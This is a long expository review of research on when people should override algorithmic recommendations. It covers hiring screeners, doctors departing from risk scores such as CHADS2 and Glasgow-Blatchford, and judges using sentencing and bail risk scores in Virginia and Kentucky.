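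Screeners approved about 50 of every 100 applicants in the group they assessed. In the automatic group, about 80 of every 100 had an interview, and most of the rest had already withdrawn. The extra 30 are people whom the algorithm rated highly but the screeners would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. Because assignment to the groups was random, any extra job offers must have come from these 30. Cowgill estimates that 37 percent of them passed their interviews and received an offer, or about 11 more offers per 100 applicants.

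Applicants whom the algorithm approved but screeners would have rejected were 14 percent more likely to receive an offer than those whom both approved. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer, and less likely to mention a competing one. More of them lacked elite degrees, referrals or previous experience. Interviewers rated them about as highly as others for general aptitude and more highly for leadership and cultural fit, even though people often think humans are better than algorithms at recognizing those last two qualities.

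Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day. Lines of code are a crude measure, since a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines, but the company had other engineers review all code and did not reward people for the number of lines. The estimate also depends on a small group, since by Cowgill's figures no more than about 40 of the people hired would otherwise have had no interview. The paper is an unfinished draft with several comparisons left blank and a few numbers that differ between the abstract and the text, so the exact sizes of the effects are less reliable than their direction.

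Cowgill also asked whether screeners could improve on the algorithm if they knew its choice. In the automatic group, screeners learned that the algorithm had recommended an interview, then recorded whether they agreed and rated the applicant from 1 to 5. They agreed in 85 percent of cases, excluding withdrawals, compared with 60 percent when they judged applicants without knowing the algorithm's choice. Their ratings predicted who would pass the interview, but adding them to the algorithm's score did not improve the prediction.

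This experiment comes close to a test of overrides, with two limitations. Applicants would get an interview even if the screeners disagreed with the algorithm, so the screeners may have taken less care than usual. They also saw only the résumé, which the algorithm had already used. The experiment shows that screeners weighed the contents of résumés badly, but it could hardly have uncovered much private information.

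### How noise helps an algorithm learn

The algorithm learned from the decisions of the company's own screeners but chose better than they did. Cowgill explains this with a model in which inconsistent decisions act as accidental experiments. When a recruiter dislikes a certain kind of applicant but occasionally interviews one anyway, perhaps because of good weather or a sports victory, those interviews create a record of how such applicants perform.

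In the model, a recruiter chooses between two types of applicant, one of which is more likely to pass the interview. The recruiter is biased toward the weaker type but sometimes chooses the stronger one by chance. An engineer then trains an algorithm to predict who will pass. The data do not show who had an interview, so an applicant the recruiter never chose looks the same as one who failed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stronger type passes 60 percent of interviews and the weaker type passes 30 percent. The result depends on how often the recruiter chooses the stronger type:

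| | Stronger type chosen 20% of the time | Stronger type chosen 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Passes per 100 choices, stronger type | 12 | 24 |
| Passes per 100 choices, weaker type | 24 | 18 |
| Recruiter's overall pass rate | 36% | 42% |
| Type the algorithm always chooses | Weaker | Stronger |
| Algorithm's pass rate | 30% | 60% |

If the recruiter's choices contain too little noise, the algorithm copies the recruiter's bias and removes the chance exceptions to it, so it does worse than the recruiter. With enough noise, the algorithm's choices are free of the bias, although it still underestimates how much better the stronger type is. In this example, the threshold is noise in one choice in three. If the weaker type passed only 10 percent of interviews, one in seven would be enough, because large mistakes are easier to detect.

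Noise therefore makes an otherwise unbiased recruiter's decisions worse, but it also produces information that a later algorithm can use. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, points out that very consistent experts may supply poor training data because they rarely try anything they don't already believe in. Replacing the recruiter with an algorithm also ends the accidental experiments that noise creates, much as a court that released only low scorers would learn nothing about how high scorers behave after release.

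In the model, anything the recruiter sees beyond the recorded facts is noise, which excludes broken-leg cases by assumption. The model explains how an algorithm can outperform the people it learned from, but it is not evidence of whether those people had useful private information. Cowgill reports that the algorithm's largest gains came from the kinds of applicants that screeners usually rejected but judged inconsistently, as the model predicts. The 2020 draft does not give the detailed results.

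### Trying unfamiliar candidates

An employer can also experiment on purpose. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. Both predict how likely an applicant is to receive and accept an offer if interviewed. The first picks the applicants with the highest predictions. The second ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their chances, which gives extra credit to those whose chances are more uncertain.

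Suppose one applicant has a familiar background and a predicted chance of 12 percent, with a likely range of 10 to 14. Another has an unusual background and a predicted chance of 10 percent, but the data include so few similar people that the likely range is 4 to 16. The ordinary algorithm selects the first applicant for an interview, while the exploring algorithm selects the second because the top of that applicant's range is higher. If the second applicant does well, the exploring algorithm's predictions for similar applicants will rise, and if not, the top of their range will fall.

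Li and colleagues tested both algorithms on past applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a Fortune 500 company.

| Who selects | Share of selected applicants eventually hired | Black or Hispanic share of those selected |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary algorithm | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% |

The exploring algorithm's hiring success rate was five percentage points lower than the ordinary algorithm's, but still far higher than the recruiters'. Exploration also greatly increased the number of Black and Hispanic applicants selected, although the algorithm wasn't instructed to do this. It favored them because the company had interviewed few people like them.

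This is a replay of past decisions, and the hiring rates in the table assume that applicants who were not interviewed would have done as well as interviewed applicants with similar résumés. That assumption is more plausible here than in bail, because recruiters saw much the same résumé information as the algorithm and did not meet the applicants. As another check, Li and colleagues used the random assignment of applications to recruiters. If recruiters were good at sorting applicants, the few people a strict recruiter approved should have done better than the larger number a lenient one approved, but they did not.

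The company's interviewers decided who was hired, so an algorithm could succeed by learning their preferences without finding better workers. Li and colleagues had data on the performance ratings and promotions of a small group of employees. Both algorithms' scores were more closely related to these outcomes than the scores of a model that imitated the recruiters. This is some evidence that the algorithms found better workers, but the group was small and had already passed the company's selection process.

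### Interviews

Résumé screeners have little information that an algorithm lacks, but a conversation is more likely to reveal an unusual fact that should change the algorithm's prediction. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) compared how professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same interviews with applicants for technology jobs. Most of the interviews were recordings that applicants had made alone, answering set questions. When the researchers looked up the applicants' careers a year later, the AI scores were generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' scores of whether applicants had found jobs and how senior those jobs were.

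The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer influenced how they scored the later ones. The recruiters also gave most candidates similar ratings, which made it harder to tell them apart. These findings fit the view that people add noise when they combine information. But the study measured success with any employer, and most of the largest American companies use the same AI tool, so some of the tool's apparent accuracy could come from other employers relying on its scores.

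The recruiters in this study did not see the AI's scores, so they had nothing to override. Recruiters also had nothing to override in the best-known recent experiment on AI interviews, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), which compares applicants interviewed by an AI agent with applicants interviewed by a person. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, the experiment followed applicants through job offers, starting work, retention and productivity. Human recruiters evaluated all the interviews and decided whom to hire. The experiment tests whether AI can collect information for people to judge, so its results are not evidence about whether people should be able to reject an algorithm's recommendation.

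### Recruiters who can reject AI advice

Some experiments let people accept or reject AI advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 participants to choose three of five applicants for an interview, in scenarios covering 16 occupations. The researchers matched the résumés for quality and varied the names and memberships that indicated race. In some scenarios, participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favored applicants of one race.

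Participants chose White and non-White applicants at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or balanced ones. When the recommendations favored one group, participants favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time, whether this matched common stereotypes or contradicted them. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant sometimes followed them. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 percent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

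The experiment shows that permission to override may do little to correct a biased algorithm. The applicants were equally good by design, so no choice was more accurate than another, and the experiment cannot show whether people override at the right times. Having no better reason to prefer one applicant may also have made participants more willing to follow the AI.

Evidence from working recruiters in Denmark is more favorable to human involvement. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analyzed 58,765 job searches at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal. For each job, an AI system suggested candidates, and the recruiter could use the suggestions or skip them and search the database directly. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by comparing how often qualified women and men were selected. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI, and recruiters who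 looked at its suggestions before searching for more candidates produced the fairest lists.

These recruiters made real decisions about whether to follow an algorithm, but they also chose which jobs to use it for, and may have used it on jobs where a balanced list was easier to produce. Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' changes to the AI's list led to better hires.

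AI advice can also correct a human bias. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found that evaluators rated women lower than men without AI scores, and that showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. Together with Wilson and colleagues' results, this suggests that people move toward the advice they receive, whether it makes their decisions more or less fair.

People may also put less effort into checking advice when it is good, and so miss the remaining errors. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested this theory by having 181 professional recruiters review 44 résumés with help from AI systems of different quality. Kaya and Bogers report that experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with higher-quality AI. An employer who relies on recruiters to catch the AI's mistakes may therefore get less help from them as those mistakes become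 rarer.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends experiments that randomly assign recruiters to work alone, with an AI prediction, or with a prediction and the evidence for it. Researchers would record how long recruiters take, how often they correct the AI, and how serious the remaining errors are. To learn whether the corrections lead to better hires, an employer would also have to give interviews or jobs to some of the people its recruiters wanted to reject, as the company in Cowgill's experiment did.

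## Doctors who depart from risk scores and guidelines

Doctors' decisions are easier to evaluate than bail or hiring decisions because researchers have tested many treatments in randomized trials. These trials choose at random which patients get a drug, so their results show what the drug does for patients of a given kind. Researchers can then check whether doctors in ordinary care prescribe the drug to the people it helps most. *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2022) does this for blood thinners, which doctors prescribe to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation.

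### A score for stroke risk

Atrial fibrillation makes a stroke about five times as likely, and about 5 percent of untreated patients have one each year. Warfarin, the main blood thinner at the time of the study, prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding, which can be fatal.

The CHADS2 score estimates a patient's stroke risk. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. American medical societies based guidelines on it in 2006 and 2008. These recommended a blood thinner for patients who scored 2 or more and aspirin for those who scored 0, and allowed either for those who scored 1. The score does not estimate the risk of bleeding.

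Abaluck and colleagues studied 113,270 newly diagnosed patients of the US Veterans Health Administration between 2002 and 2013. They searched the notes of nearly 5,800 doctors for the score's name and took the first mention as the point when a doctor began to use it. After that, the prescription rate for patients with scores of 0 or 1 fell by nearly five percentage points. The rate for patients with higher scores rose by less than two points, which could be due to chance. Doctors who had mentioned the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40 percent of cases, so ignorance of the score cannot explain most departures.

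In surveys, doctors say they hesitate to give warfarin to old and frail patients because it can cause bleeding. That could be a good reason to depart from a score that ignores bleeding, or doctors could be overestimating the danger. Abaluck and colleagues cite a survey in which doctors estimated the rate of brain bleeds caused by warfarin at more than ten times the rate found in research. They also cite evidence that doctors' prescribing depends on whether another of their patients has recently bled on the drug. Bail judges reacted similarly to violent crimes by people awaiting trial.

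### Who benefits from the drug

To find out whether the departures made sense, the researchers needed to know how much the drug would help each patient. They applied a machine-learning model to the records of about 4,700 people in eight randomized trials to find kinds of patients for whom the drug made an unusually large or small difference. The model's inputs included everything in the CHADS2 score and other facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure.

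With so few patients, some of the differences a model like this finds will be due to chance. The researchers therefore used the other seven trials to predict the results of each one, then compared the predictions with what happened. For strokes, the real differences between patients were about half as large as predicted, so they scaled the predictions down. Even after this adjustment, the drug's estimated reduction in the yearly chance of a stroke was about 3 percentage points for veterans near the bottom of the range and 6 for those near the top. The CHADS2 score accounted for about half of this variation.

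The same check failed for bleeding. Predicted differences in how much harm the drug would do had no reliable relation to the differences in the trial left out. Abaluck and colleagues therefore assumed that the drug adds the same risk of bleeding, 1.8 percentage points a year, for everyone. Under that assumption, the best policy is to treat the patients with the largest reduction in stroke risk. The researchers compared several ways of choosing the same number of patients, about half of the total:

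| How patients are chosen | Share of preventable strokes prevented | Strokes prevented per 10,000 patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.8% | 204 |
| By the doctors | 49.4% | 202 |
| Highest CHADS2 scores first | 56.3% | 230 |
| Largest estimated benefit first | 60.3% | 247 |

By this measure, the doctors did no better than random selection. Strict use of CHADS2 would have prevented 14 percent more strokes than they did, and strict use of the best rule 22 percent more. Making every doctor aware of the score would alone have achieved very little. The estimate for the best rule has fallen as the study has been revised. It was 47 percent in the first version and 24 percent in another.

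Abaluck and colleagues conclude that measurable differences in benefit do not justify most of the departures. They also checked whether doctors were using information the model lacked. First, they used the veterans' records to estimate which kinds of patients doctors preferred to treat, and found that trial patients of those kinds did not benefit more than the model predicted. Second, they added facts that might make a doctor cautious, such as falls, liver disease and earlier bleeding, and found that these explained little of the variation in who got the drug. Both checks rely on recorded facts, so neither can rule out good reasons that doctors never wrote down.

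### What if the drug harms some patients more than others?

The same researchers have since revised their conclusion. *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that warfarin is equally dangerous for everyone. The trials had not shown differences in harm, but they were not designed to find them, and they enrolled patients with a lower risk of bleeding. About 2.7 percent of the untreated people in the trials had a major bleed, while the researchers estimated an average risk of 5 percent among the veterans. The veterans whom warfarin would protect most from strokes also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding.

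This can reverse the order in which doctors should treat people. Suppose warfarin would lower one patient's stroke risk by 6 points and another's by 3, and that their risks of bleeding without the drug are 8 percent and 2 percent. If the drug adds 1.8 points of bleeding risk for everyone, the first patient is clearly the better candidate. But if the added harm is proportional to the existing risk, with the same average, the drug would add about 2.9 points for the first patient and 0.7 for the second. Treating people like the first would then prevent about two strokes for every bleed it caused, while treating people like the second would prevent about four.

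Whether thousands of doctors did better than strict use of the CHADS2 score depends on how warfarin's harm varies between patients, which the trials did not settle. If the harm is the same for everyone, none of the doctors did better. If it is proportional to bleeding risk, more than 90 percent did, and strict use of the score could be worse than choosing patients at random.

Some evidence supports the second assumption. In the trials, people with a higher predicted risk of bleeding bled more if they took the drug, but not if they didn't. However, a comparison across the eight trials was too imprecise to show whether the drug did more harm where bleeding was more common. Research on cancer drugs also supports the assumption. Abaluck, Agha and Shah (2025), in *Trials Avoid High Risk Patients and Underestimate Drug Harms*, found that serious adverse events increased 2.5 times as much after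 treatment began among high-risk patients as among low-risk ones. The high-risk patients were also four times less likely to enroll in trials. A doctor may therefore be right to distrust trial results for a frail patient, even without knowing anything unusual about that patient.

The revised study also considers what to do while the harm remains uncertain. One option is a rule that does as well as possible under whichever assumption about the harm is worse for it. Another is to rank patients by how likely doctors in general are to treat them, which resembles the "predicted judge" in the New York bail study. Chan reports in an abstract of *Are Guidelines Worth Following?* that this ranking does better than strict use of the existing guidelines when both are judged by their worst case. Doctors as a group thus seem to weigh strokes against bleeding in a way that the score does not, even if their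 individual decisions are inconsistent.

### Doctors as patients

*A Taste of Their Own Medicine* (Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors and their families in Sweden follow prescription drug guidelines less closely than other people do. This suggests that ignorance and poor communication are not the main reasons people depart from guidelines. The study covered 5.9 million people and used records of their pharmacy purchases to see who followed each of 63 guidelines. Some guidelines recommend drugs, such as statins after a heart attack, and others advise against drugs, such as certain sleeping pills for the elderly.

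People without a doctor in the close family followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time. The rate was 3.8 percentage points lower for otherwise similar people who were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. The gap was 8.4 points for people who were doctors themselves.

Finkelstein and colleagues considered several explanations for why doctors' families follow guidelines less. Doctors' families have high incomes, but the families of people in other well-paid occupations tend to follow guidelines more, so income should have narrowed the gap. Adjusting for five major illnesses made little difference. Doctors' families also use more prescription drugs, perhaps because they are more comfortable with them or can get them more easily. That would explain why they are more likely to take drugs that guidelines advise against, but not why they are less likely, by a similar amount,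 to take drugs that guidelines recommend.

The researchers therefore think that access to a doctor gives people information, or confidence, that leads them to disregard guidelines they don't believe are in their interest. The pregnancy guidelines fit this view, because the gap in compliance was smaller for drugs that pregnant women should never take than for drugs they should take only when clearly needed. Among the other guidelines, the gap was also somewhat larger for those with weaker evidence, but that difference could be due to chance. Even for guidelines with strong evidence, doctors' families were less likely to comply.

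Expertise is a better explanation than the others the researchers tested, but they cannot tell from their data whether doctors depart from guidelines because they know more or because they are overconfident. Nurses and pharmacists also know a lot about drugs, yet people with a nurse or pharmacist in the family follow guidelines about as often as expected for their incomes. So knowledge of drugs alone is probably not the reason. The explanation could be doctors' training in diagnosis, or that they are used to making the decision themselves.

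The study also did not measure whether people who departed from guidelines ended up healthier. The largest gap, 5.2 points, was for antibiotics, where guidelines recommend starting with a narrower drug to protect public health. A doctor who gets a broader one for a sick child may be right about what is best for the child and still harm public health. Such a doctor puts the child's interests ahead of the public's, but may still accept the medical facts behind the guideline. Finkelstein and colleagues cite three studies as evidence that departing from prescribing guidelines harms patients, but one is an earlier version of the warfarin study, and the later version no longer clearly supports that claim.

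### Swapping the doctors' decisions

A more direct way to look for private information is to compare patients whose recorded facts are identical. No algorithm that uses only those facts can tell such patients apart, so if doctors can, they must know something else. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this idea into a statistical test:

1. Find pairs of patients who have the same recorded facts, or nearly the same.
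2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' two decisions but leave the patients' outcomes as they were.
3. Count how many decisions now turn out to be wrong.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and see how often the swapped decisions are as accurate as the real ones.

If doctors respond only to the recorded facts and to noise, then chance determines which of two patients with identical records they send home, and swapping the two decisions should not reduce accuracy on average. If the real decisions are more accurate than almost all of the swapped versions, chance is an unlikely explanation.

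The test is whether the outcome Y is independent of the doctor's decision Ŷ, given the recorded facts X. It does not require a model of how doctors think or a particular algorithm to compare them with.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or intestines. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps with this decision by combining nine facts about the patient, including blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home, according to guidelines. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

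The researchers found 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to accuracy because the two patients had the same outcome or the doctors had made the same decision about both. In the other 44, only one patient needed to be in the hospital, and the doctors had admitted only one. They chose the right one 42 times. Guessing would have been right about 22 times, so the doctors almost certainly knew something that the nine facts do not include.

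Doctors may, for example, ask whether the patient takes a blood thinner such as warfarin, which makes severe bleeding more likely but is not part of the score. A hospital could also record the answer and add it to a better score, so the result applies only to algorithms that use the same nine facts.

The doctors' decisions may also have affected the outcomes. A patient in the hospital can have an urgent procedure that a similar patient at home would not get, and the procedure then makes the admission look correct. Alur and colleagues argue that this problem is limited because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure, and because the data show whether patients sent home came back. Some of the 42 correct choices could still have arisen this way.

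### Why extra information may not improve decisions

Although the doctors had useful private information, simple cutoffs on the score were often more accurate:

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, among those who needed it | Sent home, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choices | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
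| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Most of the difference comes from how many patients the doctors admitted. They admitted 86 percent, but only about 42 percent turned out to need the hospital. At that admission rate, at least 44 of every 100 patients would be admitted unnecessarily, so at most 56 percent of decisions could be correct. The doctors were right 55 percent of the time, close to that maximum. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would produce the most correct decisions of any cutoff, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care, which few doctors would accept.

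The doctors' caution also led to unnecessary admissions. Admitting only patients with scores above 1, as the guidelines suggest, would have avoided about five of these per 100 patients, but it would have missed perhaps one more patient in every 200 who needed care. Whether that is a good trade-off is a value judgment, which the doctors' private information cannot resolve.

Extra information can also fail to help when people combine it badly with what is already on record. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on a recorded fact and an unrecorded one. The algorithm uses the exact value of the recorded fact but has no access to the other. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is high or low, and the expert's forecasts include some random error. The expert can easily be less accurate than the algorithm, even though the expert's forecasts contain information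 unavailable to it. The best prediction would use the algorithm for the recorded fact and the expert for the unrecorded one.

In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sort patients into groups within which no algorithm from a chosen family can make useful distinctions, then check whether doctors' decisions predict outcomes within each group. In an invented example, an algorithm cannot distinguish among 100 patients, 40 of whom need hospital care, so it can only give each a 40 percent risk. If doctors admit 60 of the 100, including 35 of the 40 who need care, the estimate can rise to 58 percent for the patients they admitted and fall to 12.5 percent for those they sent home.

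The researchers prove that such a correction improves on every algorithm in the family by an amount that depends on how closely the doctors' decisions track the outcomes. Apart from a small error in forming the groups, the average squared error of the predictions falls by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)², where Cov(Y, Ŷ) is the covariance between the outcome Y and the doctor's decision Ŷ within the group. In the example, the covariance is 0.35 − 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.11, so the error must fall by at least 0.048, and it falls from 0.24 to about 0.19. If the covariance is zero, the doctors' decisions add nothing to the predictions for that group, and the method does not use them.

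For the bleeding patients, the method produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions added information that neither the score nor a simple decision tree could supply. In a separate test on X-rays, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that human judgment improved the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, and that they could identify these patients in advance. These results suggest that a hospital could allow doctors discretion in the kinds of cases where it helps and rely on the algorithm in the rest.

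### Doctors who differ in skill

The swapping test pools the decisions of many doctors, so a few very perceptive ones could account for much of the result. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) studied differences between doctors directly, using radiologists who check chest X-rays for pneumonia. Radiologists diagnose it at very different rates, usually explained by some being more cautious and so having a lower cutoff. The researchers also estimated how much radiologists differ in skill, by comparing how often each one diagnosed pneumonia with how often each one missed it. If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would always miss fewer cases.

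Differences in skill explain 39 percent of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia. They also explain nearly 80 percent of the variation in how many cases radiologists miss, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, whose summary of the study mentions more than 4 million potential cases. Radiologists regard a missed case as worse than a false alarm, so those who are less able to tell who has pneumonia sensibly diagnose it in more patients.

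This is why a uniform rule can do harm. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients have pneumonia and that a missed case is ten times as bad as a false alarm. The table uses invented numbers for two radiologists, each of whom diagnoses the patients whose X-rays look most suspicious to them:

| | Diagnoses 12 of 100 | Diagnoses 30 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 1 missed, 3 false alarms (total harm 13) | 0 missed, 20 false alarms (total harm 20) |
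| Less skilled | 5 missed, 7 false alarms (total harm 57) | 1 missed, 21 false alarms (total harm 31) |

The more skilled radiologist should diagnose 12 patients and the less skilled one 30. A guideline that made both diagnose 12 would nearly double the harm done by the less skilled radiologist, while making both diagnose 30 would lead the more skilled one to treat many healthy people. Training the less skilled radiologist to read X-rays as well as the other would reduce the harm from 31 to 13, which no rule about cutoffs could do. Chan and colleagues likewise estimate that policies to improve skill would work better than uniform guidelines.

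A uniform cutoff on a risk score replaces both the doctor's ranking of patients and the doctor's own cutoff. It would help radiologists who rank patients less accurately than the score does, but hold back those who rank them more accurately. The argument against uniform rules is therefore strongest when a rule only sets how many patients to diagnose, and weaker when it also ranks patients better than the doctor would.

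The more skilled radiologist diagnoses 12 patients and the less skilled one 30, and each misses one case. The 18 additional diagnoses allow the less skilled radiologist to find four people with pneumonia whom a stricter cutoff would have missed. A researcher who assumed that the two were equally skilled would wrongly conclude that the additional diagnoses found nobody, because both radiologists miss the same number of cases.

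## What happened when courts were given risk scores

When a court starts using a risk score, researchers can compare judges' decisions with and without it. They can't make that comparison when they study only judges who already have a score, as Angelova and colleagues did with bail judges. Virginia's courts began using a risk score for sentencing in 2002. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges changed their sentences in response, but detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

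### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a score to choose them. The score predicts whether a person will be convicted of another felony within three years of returning to the community. It applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses whom the state's guidelines would otherwise send to jail or prison. If the score is below a cutoff, the front page of the judge's worksheet recommends an alternative punishment, usually probation, but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

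Stevenson and Doleac first checked whether judges paid attention to the box by comparing defendants who scored just below the cutoff with similar defendants who scored just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Even so, in the 2019 version of the study, judges followed only 44 percent of the recommendations to divert someone from jail or prison, and they diverted 16 percent of the people who had no such recommendation. Hausman (2024), in *Risk Assessment as Policy*, cites higher override rates from the same research, 57 percent for recommendations to divert and 27 percent for recommendations against diversion.

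The researchers compared offenders who were eligible for the score with those who were not, before and after 2002, to separate its effect from general trends. The incarceration rate for eligible offenders did not change. Sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk, but rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The state intended the score only to make sentences milder, but judges seem to have treated an unticked box as a reason to be stricter.

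This may explain why other research on the same courts seems more favorable. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions, which found that the recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16 percent for drug crimes, 11 percent for fraud and 6 percent for larceny. Those figures cover only low-risk offenders, so they are compatible with no overall change if people above the cutoff received harsher sentences, as Stevenson and Doleac found.

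The share of eligible offenders convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing did not fall, even though prison time shifted from low-risk to high-risk people. That shift should have reduced crime by locking up more of the people likely to offend. The main estimate in Stevenson and Doleac's (2023) *Online Appendix* is a rise of 0.8 percentage points from a base of about 12 percent, which could be due to chance.

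The researchers found no sign that prison made high-risk people more likely to offend after release, which could have explained the result by cancelling out the benefit of locking them up. People just above the cutoff, who received longer sentences, were less likely to face new felony charges even seven years later.

The score's weakness is a more plausible reason. In random pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the person who reoffended had the higher score only 58 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the New York bail score. Stevenson and Doleac built their own machine-learning score from more facts, and it reached only 59 percent. They think prediction is harder here partly because everyone with a score had been convicted of a similar kind of offense. The state's score still had some predictive value. Among people who stayed out of custody, the reconviction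 rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth than in the least risky tenth.

### Leniency toward the young

Stevenson and Doleac also looked at which recommendations judges overrode. Being under 30 adds 13 points to a person's score, more than the 9 points for five or more adult incarcerations. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a milder sentence because they consider young people less responsible for their actions.

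The appendix compares defendants who had the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge. Defendants under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants, and women received sentences about 12 percent shorter than those of men. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants.

As far as the records can show, judges were not correcting the score's errors about certain groups when they made these exceptions. The differences hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for their own score, which used more information, including race. For young people, the most likely explanation is that judges had goals besides preventing crime, which is the problem of omitted payoffs. Mercy can't explain why Black defendants received longer sentences than others with the same score. That looks more like bias, although the cases may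 have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

If judges knowingly release young people who are likely to offend, a researcher who measures only crime will overestimate how often judges misread the risk. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that this may have inflated the gains predicted by simulations like the one in New York. Leniency toward young people can't explain all the errors in bail, though, because Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm even among defendants of similar ages.

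Introducing the score increased the likelihood of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points and the length of their sentences by about 12 percent, both relative to older defendants. The gap between Black and white defendants did not change noticeably across the state, but in the courts that seemed to respond most to the score, the gap in the likelihood of incarceration widened by about 4 percentage points. That result is less certain, because chance affects which courts appear responsive.

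### If the judges had followed the score

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The answer depends on what following means, since "alternative punishment" can be probation or, for someone facing prison, a shorter term in jail. The appendix reports several versions:

| Rule for people below the cutoff | Change in share incarcerated | Further change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones |
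|---|---|---|
| Nobody is incarcerated | −19 points | +12 points |
| People facing jail go free; people facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7 points | +8 points |

In both versions, people above the cutoff keep the sentences they actually received. In a third version, they receive the average sentence for their score and guideline range. Sentences then become shorter overall, but the share of people incarcerated rises by about 5 percentage points, because averaging gives some custody to people whom judges would have given none.

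Strict adherence to the risk scores could have greatly reduced prison time, but the difference in treatment between young and older defendants would have changed two or three times as much as it did. By overriding the scores, judges gave up some of that reduction but protected many young people from the scores' effects. Whether that was the better outcome is a value judgment. The simulations don't estimate the effect on crime, because the researchers thought it too speculative to guess what imprisoned people would have done if free.

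Judges also used the score less over time. In the early years they diverted 45 to 50 percent of the people it rated as low risk, but by 2017 this had fallen to between 35 and 40 percent. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the score. One judge compared consulting it to visiting psychics. The researchers suggest that the score may have received the most attention when it was new and training sessions encouraged its use, or that judges may have tried it and not found it useful.

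### Kentucky: the same scores with and without a recommendation

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so it is hard to tell which of them changes decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately, which allowed Albright (2025) to isolate the effect of the recommendation in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

Kentucky's score ran from 0 to 24 points. A court employee phoned the judge within a day of the arrest, described the case, and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but did not give the exact score. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from people at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk". The score was still calculated the same way.

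In the about 131,000 cases Albright studied, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants for whom judges did not require money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

The 30 to 40 percent effect that Albright emphasizes comes from defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is very similar to one with 14, but the judge hears "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second. Before the law took effect, having 13 points instead of 14 raised the chance of a lenient decision by 6.5 percentage points. Afterward, when 13 points also brought a recommendation, it raised the chance by 12.7 percentage points. The difference of 6.2 percentage points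 is an increase of about 40 percent relative to the 16 percent of people with 14 points who received lenient decisions.

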